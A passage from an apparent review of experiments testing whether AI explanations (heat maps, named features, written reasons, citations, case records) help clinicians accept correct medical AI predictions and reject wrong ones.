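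The validation sets for the tissue images had only two images from each rare group, so one image could change a group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. With so few images, a developer can't reliably choose the best settings or tell whether a repair has worked. Collecting more images from patients in the rare groups would help with both.

### Which checks catch which faults

The table also includes faults from earlier sections. A "yes" under explanation means the method can point to the fault, but an experiment or a subgroup test should then confirm it.

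| Fault | Test at a new hospital | Subgroup or matched test | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relies on a hospital's marker | Yes, if the new hospital's markers differ | Yes, if the source of each film is known | Yes, with heat maps |
| Relies on chest drains | No, if doctors there use drains too | Yes, once someone labels the drains | Yes, with named internal features |
| Relies on the scanner | Yes, if the scanners there don't predict disease in the same way | Yes, if the hospital recorded the scanner | Unlikely with heat maps |
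| Responds to a pink tint | Only if the lighting or cameras differ | Only if someone measures the tint | Yes, with counterfactual images |
| Relies on race or sex | No, if they predict the disease in the same way there | Yes, if the records include them | Only if the auditor already suspects them |
| Misses subtle fractures | Not from the overall AUC | Yes, once someone labels them | No |
| Treats asthma as protective | No, if doctors there also treat asthma patients aggressively | No, because the predictions are correct | Yes, in a readable model |
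| Relies on a faint, unrecorded cue that works everywhere | No | No | Not reliably |

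## Do explanations help clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Even after an audit and a repair, a model will misdiagnose some patients, and the clinician is often the last person who can notice. Amann and colleagues expected explanations to help clinicians catch these errors, while Ghassemi and colleagues expected clinicians to read too much into them. Researchers can settle the question with experiments, but not with surveys of trust. In the experiments, they give clinicians cases with known answers, show them an AI's predictions with or without explanations, and count the right decisions.

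### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

Some experiments can't test whether explanations help clinicians spot wrong predictions because the AI never makes a mistake. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 telehealth providers to diagnose strep throat from a list of symptoms and a smartphone photograph of the throat. Each provider judged four patients using a standard symptom checklist, then four others using an AI prediction. The prediction came with the system's error rates, a chart of how much signs such as pus contributed to it, or similar photographs.

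The providers were more accurate with the AI than with the checklist. They also agreed with the AI more often, though they said they trusted it less. But the team had written the predictions by hand and made all of them correct, so anything that persuaded providers to agree would have raised their accuracy. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the three additions would help a provider reject a wrong prediction.

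A fair test includes wrong predictions, and ideally it records each clinician's own answer before the AI's appears. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two rates from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

- The adoption rate covers cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer.
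- The resistance rate covers cases in which the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the clinician kept the right answer.

Someone who ignores the AI has an adoption rate of 0% and a resistance rate of 100%, and someone who always follows it has the reverse. An explanation that only makes the AI more convincing raises adoption and lowers resistance. An explanation that helps clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones should raise at least one rate without lowering the other.

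Average accuracy combines the two. With n₁ cases of the first kind and n₂ of the second, an explanation changes the number of right answers by

n₁ × (change in adoption rate) + n₂ × (change in resistance rate)

If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, n₁ is larger than n₂. Accuracy can then go up while clinicians get worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

### A model that used age as a shortcut

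Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues (2023) tested heat maps on a model with a planted fault. In the study, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The AI rated each diagnosis from the chest X-ray, and about half the clinicians also saw a heat map.

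Some of the ratings came from models that the team had deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to pneumonia, such as low-density bones. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
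| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment therefore can't rule out that heat maps prevent more than half of the loss, but it gives no good evidence that they prevent any.

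This was a fairly easy test for the explanations, because the maps highlighted areas outside the lungs. Even so, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, work out that it indicated age, realise that the model was using age as a shortcut, and then discount the rating. Jabbour, quoted by the University of Michigan, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, whereas an auditor with hundreds of such maps might spot the pattern.

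On these averages, clinicians without heat maps would need about four cases with the standard model to make up for the harm done by the biased model in one case. With heat maps they would need about two, but that improvement could be due to chance.

### Boxes, typical films and named features

Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation. Their 220 participants were US physicians, most still in training, and 132 were radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the suspicious areas, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis to compare with the patient's.

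| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with typical films |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped physicians accept correct advice. They made no significant difference when the advice was wrong, but each physician saw only two such cases. Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that the boxes made the advice more convincing without helping physicians check it. The type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful physicians said the advice was, so asking them would not have revealed the boxes' effect on their decisions.

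This experiment can't show that either kind of explanation is better than none, because every participant saw the advice with an explanation. Three radiologists also made the explanations by hand, and a real heat map might be less tidy and less faithful to the model.

Another experiment used named features in its explanations, because a highlighted area could contain several things. The system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* looks for features such as "grey patterns" or black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It outlines each feature on the photograph. The study's 116 clinicians first diagnosed moles unaided, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with its explanations as well.

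| | Alone | AI | AI with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on melanomas and on benign moles. The diagnosis alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and neither change between the last two columns was statistically significant. But the clinicians' trust in the system rose by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, both statistically significant increases.

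When the clinicians agreed with the system, they trusted it slightly more if its reasons overlapped with their own. But telling them that the system was uncertain did not noticeably reduce their trust. Doctors would probably be better at catching mistakes if their trust depended more on the system's uncertainty and less on whether its reasons matched their own.

### What the explanation adds to the prediction

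Neurosurgeons showed much the same pattern in another experiment. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps, about seven readings out of 875, was not statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed after seeing a heat map, 31% changed for the worse.

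Two experiments had better results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Those who saw explanations with the AI's predictions had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the predictions. Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the group with explanations must have raised fewer false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy films with explanations and 68% without.

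In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 moles while a camera tracked their eyes. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with an AI that gave none, a significant difference. When the dermatologists disagreed with the AI, their eyes fixed on more points, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort.

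Across these experiments, explanations add about one to five points to the accuracy people reach with a prediction alone. Some of the gains are probably real. But explanations can raise average accuracy even while making people worse at rejecting wrong predictions, as long as most of the predictions are right.

Clinicians can also behave differently in a hospital than in an experiment. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in which 45 emergency physicians received an AI's predictions and Grad-CAM heat maps while they read the chest X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so the heat maps neither helped nor misled them.

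### Reasons written by a language model

Large language models can now write the explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such text with older methods. In its first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 moles were melanomas. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Each participant saw one of four displays, and the table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

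| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they differed only in how convincing they were. Written reasons still gave the largest improvement overall, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the plain prediction, because five predictions in six were right. On these figures, written reasons would lose their advantage over the plain prediction if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

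A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the text, giving reasons for whatever diagnosis the classifier had made, so the text didn't describe how the classifier had reached its answer. GPT-4V rarely invented signs that weren't there. When the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, GPT-4V mentioned that the mole's two halves had different shapes. A dermatologist might know that this is weak evidence, but a member of the public usually doesn't.

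In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient and attribute this to their medical knowledge.

That may be partly right, but without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, so at that accuracy the AI could have overturned only about 44 correct diagnoses across the whole group. The low baseline also explains why a correct prediction could help so much. Overall, the AI raised accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. Testing whether doctors can resist wrong predictions requires doctors who would often have been right without the AI.

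A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that training helps. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

Of the four displays, written reasons improved the physicians' accuracy the least, though the differences could be due to chance. But with written reasons, physicians who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). A doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, but the experiment didn't allow the physicians to do either.

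### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to make the diagnosis as well as explain it. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three saw either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 patients from a brief description and a CT or MRI scan.

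| Format | Accuracy of GPT-4 | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first choice | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The last column gives ranges because the results depended on whether the explanation was also wrong. Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was right.

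The table doesn't support that very well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. They followed right ones somewhat more often with the reasoning, at 91% to 94% compared with 81% to 90%. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which accounts for part of that group's advantage.

Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. When the team kept only the patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Accuracy on those patients was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues object that this restriction leaves out the patients for whom the AI's help mattered most. The experiment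 shows fairly clearly that asking for step-by-step reasoning can produce better advice, but it is less certain whether the reasoning also helps a radiologist judge that advice.

The result for the list is more worrying, since doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth. However, the three formats were wrong about different patients. The radiologists also gave no answer before they saw the AI's, so some who "followed" a wrong diagnosis may have reached it themselves.

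GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much more accurate. Their mistakes will be rarer, and possibly harder to spot.

### Citations

Some medical AI systems show their sources so that doctors can check an answer. Chanda and colleagues built one called CORA, which searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, answers a question from the passages it finds, and cites them. They tested it in 2026 with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after their residency. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and then kept or changed their original choice.

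The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted CORA's right answers in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted its wrong answers in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. These results differed greatly between answers with and without a source that the physician judged supportive.

| Physician's rating of the sources | Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted | Physician right, CORA wrong: resisted |
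| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A source can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues think such a source may be more dangerous than no source, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

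Suppose for a moment that supportive citations caused the whole difference. They would raise adoption by 42.9 points and lower resistance by 57.2. By the formula given earlier, they would produce more right answers overall only if

0.429 × n₁ > 0.572 × n₂

which means that n₁ has to be at least 1.3 times n₂. In this experiment, there were 171 cases in which the physician was wrong and CORA right, and 48 of the opposite kind, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Citations would therefore have come out well ahead. But n₁ exceeds n₂ only when the AI is more accurate than the physician. For a specialist who is exactly as accurate as the system, the two numbers are equal, and for every 100 cases of each kind, citations would gain 43 right answers and lose 57.

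The break-even ratio of 1.3 is a rough estimate because the resistance rates come from only 48 decisions. Given sampling error, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.3.

A bigger problem is that Chanda and colleagues did not randomize the citations. Every physician saw them with every answer, and "support" was the physician's own rating, made after CORA's answer had appeared. A physician who was already starting to agree with the answer may have been more likely to rate a source as supportive. The figures therefore don't show what would happen if a developer removed the citations. To test this, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it, or with no passage at all. They also mention earlier work in which citations raised people's stated trust even when the researchers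 had chosen the sources at random. Those participants weren't experts, though, and an increase in stated trust doesn't show that the citations changed their decisions.

The physicians had good reason to rely on the sources, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found support and 66% of the others. They would have done better to follow CORA more often. They answered correctly in 141 of the 219 cases in the table, and following CORA every time would have given them 171 correct answers. They got 61 cases wrong by rejecting good advice and 17 by accepting bad advice. This count treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't, and the result depends on CORA being more accurate than the physicians. But it does show that overreliance can be less common than rejecting good advice, even if it is more alarming.

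### Fifty-one studies of medical images

Ud Din and colleagues searched for every study up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of an AI that reads medical images. They found 51, nearly half published in 2025. Most tested heat maps or similar methods. The table shows how many studies directly measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
| --- | --- | --- |
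| Clinicians' understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 |

Nearly all studies measured whether clinicians liked or understood the explanations, but only six properly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Of the six, two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results, and one found no effect.

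The evidence is weaker than the count suggests. Of the 51 studies, 33 involved ten or fewer clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, though they describe their own sample-size rules as somewhat arbitrary. The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions also include some of the benefit of the AI itself, not just of explanations. In one of the 23, the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, the AI's predictions improved accuracy but the heat maps added no measurable benefit.

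The more careful experiments were also less encouraging about heat maps. In one of the eight low-risk studies, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations and were most accurate with the simplest version. In another, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood an explanation better than they did. The review also describes an experiment it excluded because people had designed the explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

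There are too few direct comparisons to rank explanation methods. Ud Din and colleagues think explanations based on examples or named concepts work better than heat maps, which is plausible because comparing cases takes more thought than glancing at a highlighted area. Their strongest evidence for examples is an experiment that compared counterfactual images with two kinds of heat map, but its 118 participants were not medical experts, and it mainly measured trust, satisfaction and understanding. The two positive safety results come from groups of 10 and 16 clinicians. Prinster and colleagues found that when the advice was right, physicians did worse with typical films than with boxes.

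None of the 51 studies measured what happened to patients, and none followed clinicians for long enough to see whether they learned when to distrust a system. The review also covers only images, so it provides no evidence about explanations for models that use patient records.

### Which clinicians benefit

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations help experts most. Experts might be expected to benefit most because they can recognise a bad reason. In the melanoma study with 116 clinicians, those with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanations than the others. The clinicians who were most accurate with the plain AI rarely used dermoscopy, and they lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. But Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, cite an experiment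 in which less experienced clinicians benefited but experts did not gain significantly.

Part of the answer may be that the people who most need the AI's help are also the least able to check it. In the experiment with the public, Xu and colleagues identified participants who never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. Before seeing any advice, these participants were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. With the AI, the two groups were similarly accurate, so the first group gained more from it on average.

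Results for one group therefore can't be assumed to apply to another. A hospital physician and a radiologist reading the same chest X-ray start from different levels of skill, and the balance between the two kinds of case differs for each. Most of these experiments also took place online, with short case descriptions, no patient to examine and no consequences for a mistake.

### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

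If explanations do little to expose mistakes, presenting the advice differently might do more. One proposal is for clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This makes them less likely to show anchoring, a bias in which their own judgement starts from the AI's answer.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to decide before or after seeing the AI's prediction. The order made no significant difference to final average accuracy for the public or the physicians, but seeing the prediction first seemed to make people more deferential. Among physicians given written reasons, the share who never answered correctly when the AI was wrong was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the prediction first. For the public, the average increase was about 8 points and could have been due to chance.

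Kraft and colleagues found a larger benefit from a similar arrangement in a more realistic experiment with only eight participants, all sleep-medicine professionals who mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. Each worked on about 12 hours of data. They sometimes had the AI's marks from the start and sometimes made their own first, then used the AI to check them. The AI either gave only its marks or also showed its confidence and the signals it had used.

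When participants used the AI to check finished work, the explained version improved the accuracy of the marks by a median of about 30% compared with the unexplained one. Some of that gain may come from how Kraft and colleagues scored the marks. They used the same clinical standard that was used to train the AI, so anyone who moved towards the AI's answers would tend to do better. Participants took longer when they used the AI as a check, and most preferred to have it from the start.

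Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but made little difference to those who had. A doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may be better at resisting wrong advice but adopt right advice less often, which could reduce overall accuracy if the system is usually right.

Other designs make people think before they accept an answer. Kraft and colleagues describe earlier work in which users often accepted wrong suggestions unless the software forced them to stop and review the suggestions, an approach called cognitive forcing. The two studies with positive safety results in the 2026 review used related ideas. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Both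 results need repeating with more people.

### The AI's record on similar cases

Another approach is to tell clinicians how often the system has been right about similar patients. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of telling users how well an AI performs, in an experiment with 272 people. Stating its overall accuracy, which they say is the most common practice, did not improve decisions. Showing its record on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, although participants did not report understanding the system any better. The paper's summary doesn't describe the participants as clinicians, so the result may not carry over to doctors.

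Such a record works like the hospital's check of its portable-scanner films in an earlier example, which gave the doctor a better starting estimate than the model's score. Finding enough similar cases is difficult. If the AI was right about 16 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could be from about 56% to 94%. With 160 out of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. Few hospitals have 200 confirmed cases of a rare disease photographed under the same conditions. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar, which is hard if nobody has recorded the feature that causes the mistakes.
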